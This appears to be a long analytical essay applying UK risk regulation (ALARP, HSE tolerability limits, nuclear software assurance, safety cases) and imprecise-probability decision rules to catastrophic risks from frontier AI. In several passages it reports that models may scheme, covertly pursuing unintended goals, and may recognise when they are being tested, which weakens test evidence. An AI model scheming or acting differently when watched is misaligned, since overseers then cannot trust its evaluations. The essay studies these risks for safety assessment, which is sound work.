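HSE set a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. For a major industrial site, it regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

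A risk can meet one kind of limit and exceed the other. Suppose the £10 billion harm in the safeguard example consists entirely of deaths. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the harm would be about 10,000 deaths. If p is 0.001 a year and the danger falls equally on 70 million people, each person's annual risk is about 1 in 7 million, well inside the broadly acceptable band. Yet a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of killing 10,000 people is five times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50. HSE warns that this limit may not suit risks very different from those of industrial sites, so the comparison does not settle the case. But a developer that reported only the risk to each individual would leave out the chance of many people dying at once, which is the main reason for concern about catastrophic AI failures.

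### Gross disproportion in the safeguard example

Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safeguard is worth adopting only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the owner must adopt the safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. No simple formula determines when a cost is grossly disproportionate, but the larger the initial risk, the more the cost must outweigh the benefit before the owner can reject the safeguard.

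HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* told inspectors of hazardous sites to divide the cost of preventing one death by the value of preventing it. Even when the risk was close to broadly acceptable, the owner had to adopt a measure if the result was 1 or less, and perhaps if it was 2. At the edge of the unacceptable band, the threshold was at least 10. Inspectors used professional judgement between those two points. HSE has since withdrawn the note, so the threshold of 10 shows how inspectors have applied the test but is not a current rule.

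If p is 0.001, the £40 million safeguard averts £5 million of expected harm, so a developer that maximises expected value would refuse it. With a factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £50 million to avert that expected harm, so the safeguard is compulsory.

More generally, the safeguard averts £5,000p million of expected harm. If F is the factor, the duty begins when 40 = F × 5,000p, or p = 0.008/F. A factor of 1 gives the expected-value threshold of 0.008, a factor of 2 lowers it to 0.004, and a factor of 10 to 0.0008.

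People who favour expected value will question spending £40 million to avert £5 million of harm when the money might save more lives elsewhere. But HSE does not let a railway operator refuse a safety investment on the grounds that the health service could use the money better, since that choice belongs to the government. The person who creates the risk also bears the duty to reduce it, while other people may suffer the harm. In addition, the developer knows the price of the safeguard fairly well, but HSE told inspectors that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Requiring the developer to spend up to several times the estimated harm protects the public if that estimate is too low. A Bayesian would prefer to correct the estimate, which works only if the person making it is honest about the possible error.

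The disproportion test determines whether a developer must add a safeguard, but it does not settle whether to deploy the system. If p is 0.02, expected value favours not deploying, while the test only requires the developer to add the safeguard. Any prohibition has to come from the upper limit of tolerability or from outside ALARP. For nuclear power, HSE assessed the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks.

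Now suppose the developer can say only that p lies between 0.00001 and 0.02. The safeguard would avert between £50,000 and £100 million of expected harm, so it could cost as much as 800 times its benefit or less than half of it. The threshold of 0.0008 falls within the range for p, so the test alone cannot determine whether the developer must buy the safeguard. The burden of proof can decide this, because a developer that cannot show gross disproportion has to buy it.

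The developer might try to meet that burden by assuming how likely p is to fall in each part of the range, but the result depends on the assumption, and the developer has no evidence for one over another. If p is as likely to fall between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.01, and likewise for any other intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, there is a 58% chance that it is below 0.0008. The developer would then seem to have proved its case on the balance of probabilities. If every value in the range is equally likely, the chance is only 4%. Even the first assumption gives an average p of about 0.0026. At that value the safeguard averts £13 million of expected harm and costs only three times as much, so the developer would still have to buy it under a factor of 10.

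### Good practice and precaution

Most ALARP decisions involve no such arithmetic. Inspectors compare an employer's precautions with good practice, which HSE defines as standards it has judged to satisfy the law when employers apply them correctly in appropriate cases. An employer that prefers another method must show that the method controls the risk at least as well. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the employer must fit one, however briefly people use the machine, and cannot justify omitting it by estimating that the risk is low.

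For a new technology, employers should follow whatever good practice exists and then consider what else they could do. HSE presumes that they will take these further measures. They can often use common sense to compare the risk with the cost. For example, spending £1 million is plainly disproportionate if it spares five workers bruised knees, but plainly proportionate if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

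In 1993 HSE used this kind of judgement at Pinner Fair, which brings about 50,000 people into the centre of a London suburb each year. Its staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the rides, compared what they saw with published guidance and other fairs, and considered the views of residents, the local authority and the police. They ranked the improvements needed on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" risk, but nobody estimated the probability of a crush. The organisers changed the layout and management of the fair, and a follow-up study in 1994 found significant improvements.

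A fair is easier to judge than a language model because people can see the crowd and know from experience what goes wrong. For less familiar dangers, HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Uncertainty means knowing what affects the risk but not precisely how likely or severe the harm is. Ignorance means being unaware of some of those factors, as when a developer's list of possible failures is missing one. HSE addresses ignorance by consulting people from many disciplines and exposing its reasoning to them early. This may uncover some of the missing failures, but it cannot show that none remain. HSE does not normally expect employers to consider events that are not reasonably foreseeable, though it makes exceptions for very unlikely ones with extreme consequences, such as an earthquake at a major hazard site. A failure that no competent person had thought of could therefore fall outside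 the duty.

HSE invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the information is too uncertain to support an ordinary risk assessment. The reason can come from evidence or from a plausible account of how the harm would happen. Under the principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a failure to take preventive action. Assessors build credible scenarios and assume the worst about what they don't know. If a chemical might cause cancer, for example, they assume that exposure will cause it and set strict controls. Where the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, they may assume that it will happen and consider only its consequences.

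HSE also refuses to treat "absence of evidence of risk" as "evidence of absence of risk", though it gives some weight to thorough searches that keep finding nothing. A developer would have trouble claiming that its search was thorough if its model may recognise when it is being tested.

In the safeguard example, if we assume that the harm will happen without the safeguard, p is 1. The safeguard then averts £5 billion of expected harm, so £40 million is clearly a reasonable price. But the same assumption would justify almost any other effective safeguard, and an expected-value calculation based on it would rule out deployment. HSE limits the assumption to credible scenarios, and in a note it has since withdrawn, it told inspectors to expect measures that were "prima-facie reasonable". The developer no longer has to guess p, but somebody still has to judge which scenarios are credible and which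 measures are reasonable.

### The precedent of nuclear software

Nuclear regulators have long had to judge software whose reliability nobody could measure as well as they wanted. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), its advice to inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks operators for a two-part case. The advice is due for its next major review in December 2026.

The first part, production excellence, concerns how the makers built the system. They should follow accepted technical standards from specification to final installation, run a modern quality management system, and test every function. People who took no part in specifying or designing the system should check the result.

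The second part, independent confidence building, begins when the makers have finished. A team independent of the suppliers examines the final software, preferably with different methods, and also reviews the design process and the tests. One common method is static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. If the team finds a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, search the production process for the cause of similar errors, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. Inspectors may expect less of one part if the other is strong, but both have to be sound.

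ONR also limits how reliable an operator may claim a system is. Without a robust justification, the claim should be no better than about three failures in ten demands. The two-part case can support a stronger claim, but ONR currently considers nothing better than one failure in 10,000 demands justifiable for any single computer-based safety system. It accepts that better engineering may one day support a lower figure. Demonstrating one failure in 10,000 demands by statistical testing, at 99% confidence, would take about 46,000 tests without a failure, which matches the 4.6/n rule. ONR strongly recommends such tests, but it wants the case for software to rest mainly on non-statistical methods because the nuclear industry's international standards treat software reliability as usually assessed qualitatively.

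When several low-grade systems each reduce the same risk, ONR also lets an operator claim only about one failure in ten for them combined, because they may share faults that are hard to detect. An operator that wants more credit may have to make the full case for each system. An inspector who followed this advice would not let an AI developer simply multiply the failure rates of its model's training and its output filter. When a plant needs two different safety systems for its most important functions and one uses a computer, ONR expects the other to work without one.

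A regulator could apply the same limits to AI safeguards. The safeguard in the example halves p, so it fails to prevent the harm half the time. That is a weaker claim than three failures in ten, and the developer could make it without special justification. A filter claimed to stop 999 in 1,000 dangerous requests would need the full two-part case.

An opaque model would struggle to pass either part. Production excellence depends on a complete and unambiguous specification of how the system should behave, which nobody has for a general-purpose chat model. A model also has no readable code for static analysis to examine. In a nuclear plant, the software protects people from a reactor that engineers understand well, whereas with frontier AI the opaque model is itself the source of danger, and some of the safeguards around it are models too. ONR's advice therefore applies best to AI as a rule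 about how much protection developers may claim from a safeguard. If they cannot show how reliable it is, they may claim only a little, and must find other protection for the rest of the risk.

### Proposals for frontier AI

AI developers have mostly used tests other than ALARP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts ALARP, which appears in an international standard on risk assessment, with the capability thresholds that developers prefer. Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. They choose different baselines, and if the baseline keeps rising, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. Under ALARP, HSE normally starts from the company's own current situation and asks what would improve it, so a developer could not refuse a cheap safeguard merely because a competitor's model was just as dangerous.

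Some developers have barely said how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, which the assessment called vague and discretionary. It had given no criteria for accepting misalignment risk.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes that engineers still calculate risk when they use neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical work. It defines model risk as the expected harm from incorrect or misused outputs, and includes downstream benefits so that engineers can compare a new model with the alternatives. This should work best for a model with one known use, where engineers can trace the consequences of an error. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer would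 have to guess most of the inputs to the calculation.

Other proposals put ALARP inside a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that its own methods achieve it, which is useful in industries that change too quickly for detailed rules.

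Habli and colleagues want an AI safety case to cover ethics, the wider system and its users, and the model itself. They object that work on frontier models has concentrated on dangerous capabilities in isolation from the settings where people will use the models. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model, for example, also needs to know whether its doctors will feel able to overrule the tool.

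In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of its method. The usual argument, they say, is that developers tested a finished model and found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to record their decisions too, from the choice of training data to the model's retirement. A named person responsible for the risk would then decide whether to accept what remained or spend more on reducing it.

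One example is a model that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model learns this knowledge from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all of it because there is too much data to check. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds that this sometimes fails, and adds a further method, deliberative alignment. An inspector who followed the order of priorities set by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would spend longer on the training data, asking how much of the dangerous material the developer could have left out and at what cost. HSE prefers to remove a hazard before adding barriers around it. It would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because the reactor's power could surge when cooling water turned to steam.

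Feakins and colleagues also cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend) in tests from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. The developer would know how much risk it was accepting only if the rate in tests also held in ordinary use, which is doubtful because models may recognise when they are being tested.

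Safety cases have a mixed record. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that they work, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

### Unknown risks and unbounded harm

Asquith's test compares a risk with the cost of reducing it. If nobody knows the size of the risk, nobody can say whether £40 million is grossly disproportionate to it, so ALARP seems to fail where developers need it most. Its defenders can reply that the burden of proof is on the developer, which must add the safeguard unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. This reply works for one safeguard. But a developer that cannot prove the risk is small also cannot prove that a second or a tenth £40 million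 safeguard is disproportionate, so it may never be allowed to stop adding them.

Under HSE's withdrawn note, inspectors could accept a risk as ALARP when neither they nor the operator could identify any further measure that looked reasonable. The verdict therefore depends on how many measures they can think of. This is a weakness for AI if developers employ most of the experts, because an inspector who knows less about a model will suggest fewer ways to make it safer.

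Unbounded harm is harder to deal with. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a deployment has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. They reply that ALARP eases the problem because it lets whoever is responsible for the risk deploy when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This reply fails arithmetically, because any safeguard that removes a fraction of an infinite expected loss has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that.

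Putting a finite value on the catastrophe makes the calculation possible, but the result is extremely sensitive to tiny changes in probability. At £1 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of £8 quadrillion, leaving aside future generations. With a disproportion factor of 10, a £40 million safeguard would be compulsory if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 2 billion, and nobody can tell whether a safeguard for an opaque model achieves that reduction.

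*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives a different answer, which is to prohibit the activity. HSE says that society finds some risks unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because the consequences are too extreme. HSE has banned few activities, usually because nobody could control the danger with confidence. One was the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour. If a regulator applied the principle strictly to extinction, it would have to prohibit any model that could credibly cause it. A less strict regulator would need some other way to decide which small chances to tolerate, and comparing cost with risk does not provide one. ALARP is much more useful for large but limited harms, such as the £10 billion loss in the safeguard example.

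### Good practice for a new technology

The other serious objection is that ALARP normally relies on good practice, and AI has little settled good practice. Feakins and colleagues count this among the greatest difficulties for AI safety cases. A car maker can derive its safety requirements from an established international standard, but frontier AI developers have no equivalent standard.

British regulators have handled new technologies before. HSE looks to comparable fields for good practice it can transfer or adapt, and the rules on genetically modified micro-organisms require precautions to keep up with scientific knowledge. Where reliability data are missing, ONR expects a thorough technical examination, a review of precedents, an independent assessment if the system is complex, and periodic reviews as knowledge improves. An AI developer could do all of this now, for example by giving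 outside testers access to the model and recording why it rejected each further safeguard.

Someone would still have to judge whether the developer had done enough. In Britain, a precaution that companies already use becomes good practice only when HSE has evaluated and recognised it, and HSE tells its staff not to enforce a higher standard just because a few employers have adopted one. Under the same rule, one AI laboratory's voluntary safeguards would not automatically bind the others. If developers wrote the standard themselves, they could settle on precautions that were cheap for all of them, and a court that compared one developer with the rest would find no fault.

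In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving its tolerability framework to new web pages. It does not intend to change the framework's principles. The nuclear regulator, ONR, also relies on that framework, and ONR (2017) describes its own account of risk-based decisions as a complement to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

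## The case for using ranges of probability

If a developer can say only that p lies between 0.00001 and 0.02, people who favour imprecise probability think it should report the whole range and base its decision on that, because the evidence does not support a single number. The developer could instead pick a number from the range and act on it, or buy the safeguard because it cannot prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

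The statistician Peter Walley set out the mathematics in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), and the philosopher Isaac Levi had defended a similar view since the 1970s. Levi thought people who refuse to name a number are not necessarily confused about what they believe. He wrote that the refusal may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any particular number would be arbitrary given the evidence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

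### Credal sets

A credal set (Levi's term) contains every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. In the safeguard example, one member thinks p is 0.00001, another thinks it is 0.02, and others hold every value in between. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by the usual rules of probability.

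The lower expectation of an option is the lowest expected value any member gives it, and the upper expectation is the highest. Deploying without the safeguard has a lower expectation of −£100 million, from the member who thinks p is 0.02, and an upper expectation of £99.9 million, from the member who thinks p is 0.00001.

Walley interprets the two ends of a probability range as prices. Suppose a ticket pays £100,000 if the harm occurs. The developer would buy it for up to £1 and sell it for £2,000 or more, but would do neither at prices in between. A Bayesian with a single probability has a single price, and would buy the ticket for anything less or sell it for anything more.

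Refusing both sides of a bet breaks Savage's first postulate, that a person can rank any two acts. Defenders of ranges reply that being undecided differs from being indifferent. An extra £10 a year should decide between two jobs if you are indifferent between them, but it will probably make no difference if you cannot compare them because one is in law and the other is on a farm. They think people with little evidence about a risk often cannot compare their options, and that no rule of rationality requires them to pretend they can.

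### Thin evidence

A developer with years of operating records and one that has only discussed the risk for an afternoon might both estimate its probability at 0.001. If they reported ranges instead, the first might give 0.0008 to 0.0012 and the second 0.00001 to 0.02.

Bayesians can correctly answer that new evidence will move the second developer's estimate much more than the first's, but this doesn't explain why someone might reasonably treat the two risks differently today. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a famous example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The choices make sense if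 the probability of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and people prefer odds they know. Critics reply that people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

I think a stronger argument is that no single distribution can represent having no idea. Spreading belief evenly over p seems as neutral as spreading it evenly over the order of magnitude of p, but the developer's probability that p was below 0.0008 was 4% under the first distribution and 58% under the second. A credal set can include both distributions.

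Ranges also arise when each input probability is precise but nobody knows how the inputs are related, as with a developer's stacked safeguards. Averaging experts' opinions can make failures look dependent when every expert considers them independent. Suppose one expert gives each of two failures a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the failures are independent. Averaging their opinions gives each failure a probability of 1/2 and a joint failure a probability of 5/18, whereas independence would make it 1/4. Levi's theory has the same problem because it requires a credal set to include every weighted average of its members.

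A wide range can result from scarce evidence or from conflicting evidence, as when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other. A developer that reports a range therefore still has to say where it came from.

### Learning from clean trials

The imprecise beta model shows how a range narrows as evidence accumulates. Each member of the committee starts as if they had already seen s trials, but the members disagree about what fraction t of those trials failed. If the developer then runs n real trials and a of them fail, a member's estimate of the failure probability becomes (a + st)/(n + s). Since t can be anything between 0 and 1, the estimates range from a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s).

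*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) illustrates the general version with a bag of coloured marbles. If one of the first six marbles drawn is red and s = 2, the probability that the next is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8.

For a system that has never failed, a is 0, and with s = 2 the range is 0 to 2/(n + 2).

| Clean trials | Range for the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.167 |
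| 248 | 0 to 0.008 |
| 1,998 | 0 to 0.001 |

After ten safe systems in a row, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh would be unsafe. The range here runs from 0 to 1 in 6, and 1 in 12 is its midpoint. The lower end stays at 0 however many trials succeed, because a record without failures never shows that failures are possible.

In the safeguard example, p is the chance that a whole deployment ends in disaster, so each trial is a whole deployment. The developer would need 248 comparable deployments without a disaster to bring the upper end down to 0.008, below which it can leave out the safeguard. No frontier developer has anything like that record. The model works much better for the failure rate per request, where trials are easy to run, but then the developer needs a separate argument about how often one bad answer leads to a £10 billion loss.

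Someone also has to choose s, the number of trials needed to halve the width of the range. Bernard suggests 1 or 2, which is large enough for the range to cover the answers that several standard statistical methods would give, and small enough for it to narrow at a useful speed. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, found that 2 could be much too small for rare failures. They considered a system with four redundant components, in which an analyst expected 0.5% of failures to disable all four. After 36 failures, none of which involved more than two components, setting s = 2 cut that expectation to about 0.03%, a far larger drop than 36 observations can justify for an event that rare.

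Troffaes and colleagues would let s range from 1 to 10, which leaves the upper figure at 0.11%. They set the larger value of s by asking the analyst how many harmless observations it would take to halve the upper probability of the dangerous event. If a developer answered 10, then 1,998 clean trials would lower the upper probability only to 0.5%, five times the figure for s = 2.

### When a range cannot learn

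Although the model starts with a range of 0 to 1, it does not represent complete ignorance. A completely ignorant committee would include members so sure the system was dangerous that hardly any evidence could move them. Suppose a clean test is ten times as likely if the system is safe. A member who was 50% sure it was dangerous falls to 9%, but one who was 99.9% sure falls only to 99%, and there is always another member who was surer still. The committee's range therefore stays at 0 to 1 after any number of tests, which philosophers call belief inertia.

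Walley accepted the result as a consequence of starting with no opinion at all. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) describes his practical solution, which is to start from a set of opinions close to ignorance. The imprecise beta model does this by giving each initial opinion in the set the weight of only s trials.

Evidence can fail to narrow a range of probabilities when the test results may be wrong. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) gives conditions under which the range never narrows. Suppose an automated grader occasionally passes a harmful answer. A clean record is then possible, though very unlikely, even for a model that always gives harmful answers. The set of prior probabilities includes some arbitrarily close to certainty that the model is like that, and a clean record no longer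 rules them out, so the upper end of the range stays at 1.

AI developers are usually in this position, because graders make mistakes and models may recognise tests. To learn anything, they have to exclude the most extreme opinions before they start, for example by assuming that the model does not fail almost every time. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Excluding a few absurd opinions seems reasonable, but then the evidence alone does not determine the range.

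### Three rules for the safeguard

A developer using a single probability picks the option with the highest expected value. That option may differ from one probability to another within a range, so a developer using a range needs a further rule. The table gives the expected values for p between 0.00001 and 0.02, in millions of pounds.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Largest regret |
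|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without safeguard | −100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Deploy with safeguard | −40 | 59.95 | 40 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 99.9 |

One rule is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation. That forbids deployment, because not deploying guarantees a value of zero and both other options could have a negative expected value.

Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between an option's expected value and that of the best option for the same p. If p is 0.00001, a developer that stays out of the market forgoes £99.9 million. If p is 0.02, a developer that deploys without the safeguard is £100 million worse off than if it had stayed out. Deploying with the safeguard is never more than £40 million worse than the best option, so a developer following this rule would choose it.

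Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value for at least one member of the credal set. Each of the three options is best for some value of p in the range, so the rule permits them all. Levi allowed people to choose among the permitted options by comparing their worst outcomes, which here would again mean not deploying.

The verdicts also depend heavily on the upper end of the range. In this table the lower end stays at 0.00001.

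| Upper end of p | Highest lower expectation | Smallest largest regret | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Deploy without safeguard | Deploy without safeguard | Deploy without safeguard |
| 0.01 | Deploy with safeguard | Deploy without safeguard | Deploy with or without safeguard |
| 0.02 | Do not deploy | Deploy with safeguard | All three |
| 0.04 | Do not deploy | Do not deploy | All three |

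The first rule uses only the upper end of the range, so a developer that follows it acts exactly as a Bayesian would with a point estimate of 0.02. E-admissibility uses the whole range, but a developer could cite it to defend whatever it already wanted to do. Minimising regret gives the most moderate answer here, though someone who would bear the £10 billion harm may not care how much profit the developer would regret losing.

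A range is enough to decide on the safeguard when all three rules lead to the same choice. If the developer can defend an upper end of 0.005, it can leave out the safeguard under all three rules, and nobody needs to argue about whether p is 0.001 or 0.003.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. His argument concerns two bets offered one after the other, in one version on a coin of unknown bias. The first bet loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second is the same with heads and tails swapped. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain £5.

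For someone whose probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, each bet has an expected value anywhere from −£10 to £15. E-admissibility lets them refuse both bets in turn, even though taking both would guarantee a £5 gain. Choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value is worse, because it requires them to refuse both if they consider each bet separately. A Bayesian would never refuse both, because the first bet is favourable if the probability of heads is below 0.6 and the second is favourable if it is above 0.4, so any single probability favours at least one of them.

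The simplest reply is to choose a plan for both bets before the first one. Accepting both guarantees £5 and refusing both guarantees nothing, so every member of the committee prefers accepting both. Elga originally claimed that no decision rule for ranges could forbid refusing both, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later acknowledged that some do. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They also defend rules that permit, but don't require, refusing both bets, and point out that rules forbidding it give strange results in other cases.

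Planning ahead works only if people know what choices are coming. A developer that assesses each deployment separately could still reject two decisions that would certainly have been worth making together. That seems a good reason to assess related deployments jointly, but a weak reason to invent a precise probability. Even if no decision rule for ranges worked perfectly, there would still be just as little evidence about p.

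The debate over ranges of probability continues because much depends on it. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) defends indeterminate beliefs but warns that they might leave us clueless about how our actions affect the distant future. An Effective Altruism Forum post sharing Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses one such argument because it relies on probabilities that are not sharp.

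### Dilation

New evidence can also make a range wider, which statisticians call dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether some claim, such as an obscure theorem, is true. Someone who does know paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is correct on the heads side. They toss the coin, and it lands with the claim face up.

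Before the toss, your probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now the coin has landed heads only if the theorem is true, and your probability for that ranges from 0 to 1, so your probability of heads does too. The same thing would have happened if the "false" version had landed face up, so you knew before the toss that whatever you saw would leave you with no idea whether the coin had landed heads.

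Defenders reply that each member of the committee has reasoned correctly. Members who believe the theorem now expect heads and those who disbelieve it now expect tails, so the range has widened because they disagree about what the evidence means. This explains the result, but the wider range has a practical drawback. Suppose you can take a bet that wins £2 on heads and loses £1 on tails. Before the toss, its expected value is 50p. After you see the coin, its expected value could be anything from −£1 to £2, so if you choose by the lower expectation you will refuse the bet, and you would therefore pay up to 50p beforehand not to look.

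A developer could reason in the same way about a test that the model may have recognised as a test. A clean result might be reassuring or worthless, depending on whether it did, and running the test could leave the developer with a wider range of probabilities than before. If regulators adopt a rule based on the lower expectation, they should also require particular tests, because the rule may discourage developers from running them.

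### The ends of the range

If 0.001 is falsely precise, a critic can ask why 0.00001 and 0.02 are any better, since the developer has replaced one arbitrary number with two. The developer could express doubt about the ends of the range by using a set of ranges, but then it would have to defend the ends of that set, and so on. If it instead gave each value in the range a weight, it could average them into a single probability, which is what the range was meant to avoid.

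The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people should make their model of belief only as complicated as the decision requires. In the safeguard example, the developer can check what the decision requires by changing each end of the range. Raising the lower end from 0.00001 to 0.0001 changes none of the verdicts, so the exact figure is not worth arguing about. Lowering the upper end from 0.02 to 0.01 changes the verdict under every rule, so the developer should give people a detailed defence of the upper figure.

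A harder problem is that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to score ranges against what happens. Single probabilities can be scored so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Statisticians have proved that no rule that scores a range with a single number can have this property in its strict form. A developer that reports 0 to 1 is never wrong, and one that reports 0.00001 to 0.02 is hard to prove wrong. Point estimates have an advantage here, because they let forecasters discover how badly they had misjudged the laboratory trial of novices.

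### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales to describe uncertain findings. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and agreement of the evidence. If they can quantify the finding, they also use a likelihood scale, on which "likely" means 66% to 100%, "unlikely" means 0% to 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0% to 1%. Using both scales lets authors distinguish a small probability supported by strong evidence from one that is only a guess.

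The likelihood scale is too coarse for catastrophic AI risk. If a developer called the £10 billion harm "exceptionally unlikely", readers could not tell whether p was 0.0001, which would make the safeguard poor value, or 0.009, which would make it worth buying. The developer would have to add bands below 1%. Wilson and colleagues suggest comparing the ends of a range to familiar events such as coin tosses. For example, a range of 0.00001 to 0.02 runs roughly from the chance of seventeen heads in a row to the chance of six.

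Confidence ratings could also help to choose the range. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin rate the reliability of each probability distribution and discard those below a threshold. In their tennis example, you know that the players in one match are equally good, and you know nothing about the players in another. You might give each player an even chance in both matches, but in the second match many other probabilities are just as reliable.

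Suppose a developer has medium confidence that p is between 0.001 and 0.004, and high confidence only that it is between 0.00001 and 0.02. If it chooses by the lower expectation, it will deploy without the safeguard if it uses the narrow range, and will not deploy at all if it uses the wide one. The decision depends on how much confidence to require when £10 billion is at risk. Scientists can report the two ranges, but setting the required level of confidence is a judgement about safety, and the developer should not make it privately.

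### Conservative Bayesian inference

In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, a software engineering method in which an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever complete set of beliefs consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer.

For example, an assessor might be 90% confident, before any tests, that a system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands. They want to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. Call the confidence θ, the stricter limit ε and the target b. The worst case puts the 90% exactly at ε, where clean tests help least, and the other 10% just above b, where the system narrowly misses the target. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the target is at least

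θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This confidence reaches 99% after about 27,000 clean tests. The ordinary statistical method needs 46,000, though its 99% describes how often the method errs rather than how strongly anyone believes the result. If the assessor had started only 50% confident, they would need about 51,000 tests. If they had claimed only that the system met the target itself (ε = b), then in the worst case the tests would never raise their confidence, so testing helps only an assessor with good reason to expect the system to do better than the target.

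Engineers have applied the method to self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers. In 2020 Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues found that strong evidence from a car's design that it was safe could greatly reduce the road testing required. They also warned that some starting assumptions that seem cautious lead to overconfident conclusions.

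An opaque model benefits less, because its developer has little evidence from the design. The tests may also differ from real use. Adelard's *Research papers*, a list from a British safety consultancy, describes a 2017 method by Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo for bounding the failure rate when this happens. In a simple case, if no kind of request is more than twenty times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most twenty times the rate in the tests. A bound of 1 in 100,000 for the tests becomes 1 in 5,000 for use. But if the tests omit a kind of request that occurs in use, no multiplier is large enough.

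### Regulation from black-box evidence

Credal sets can also describe the systems a regulator wants to keep out. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can see only a system's outputs, and a provider that knows more about the system and may try to exploit that. The paper examines when the regulator can design rules under which every compliant provider enters the market and every non-compliant one stays out.

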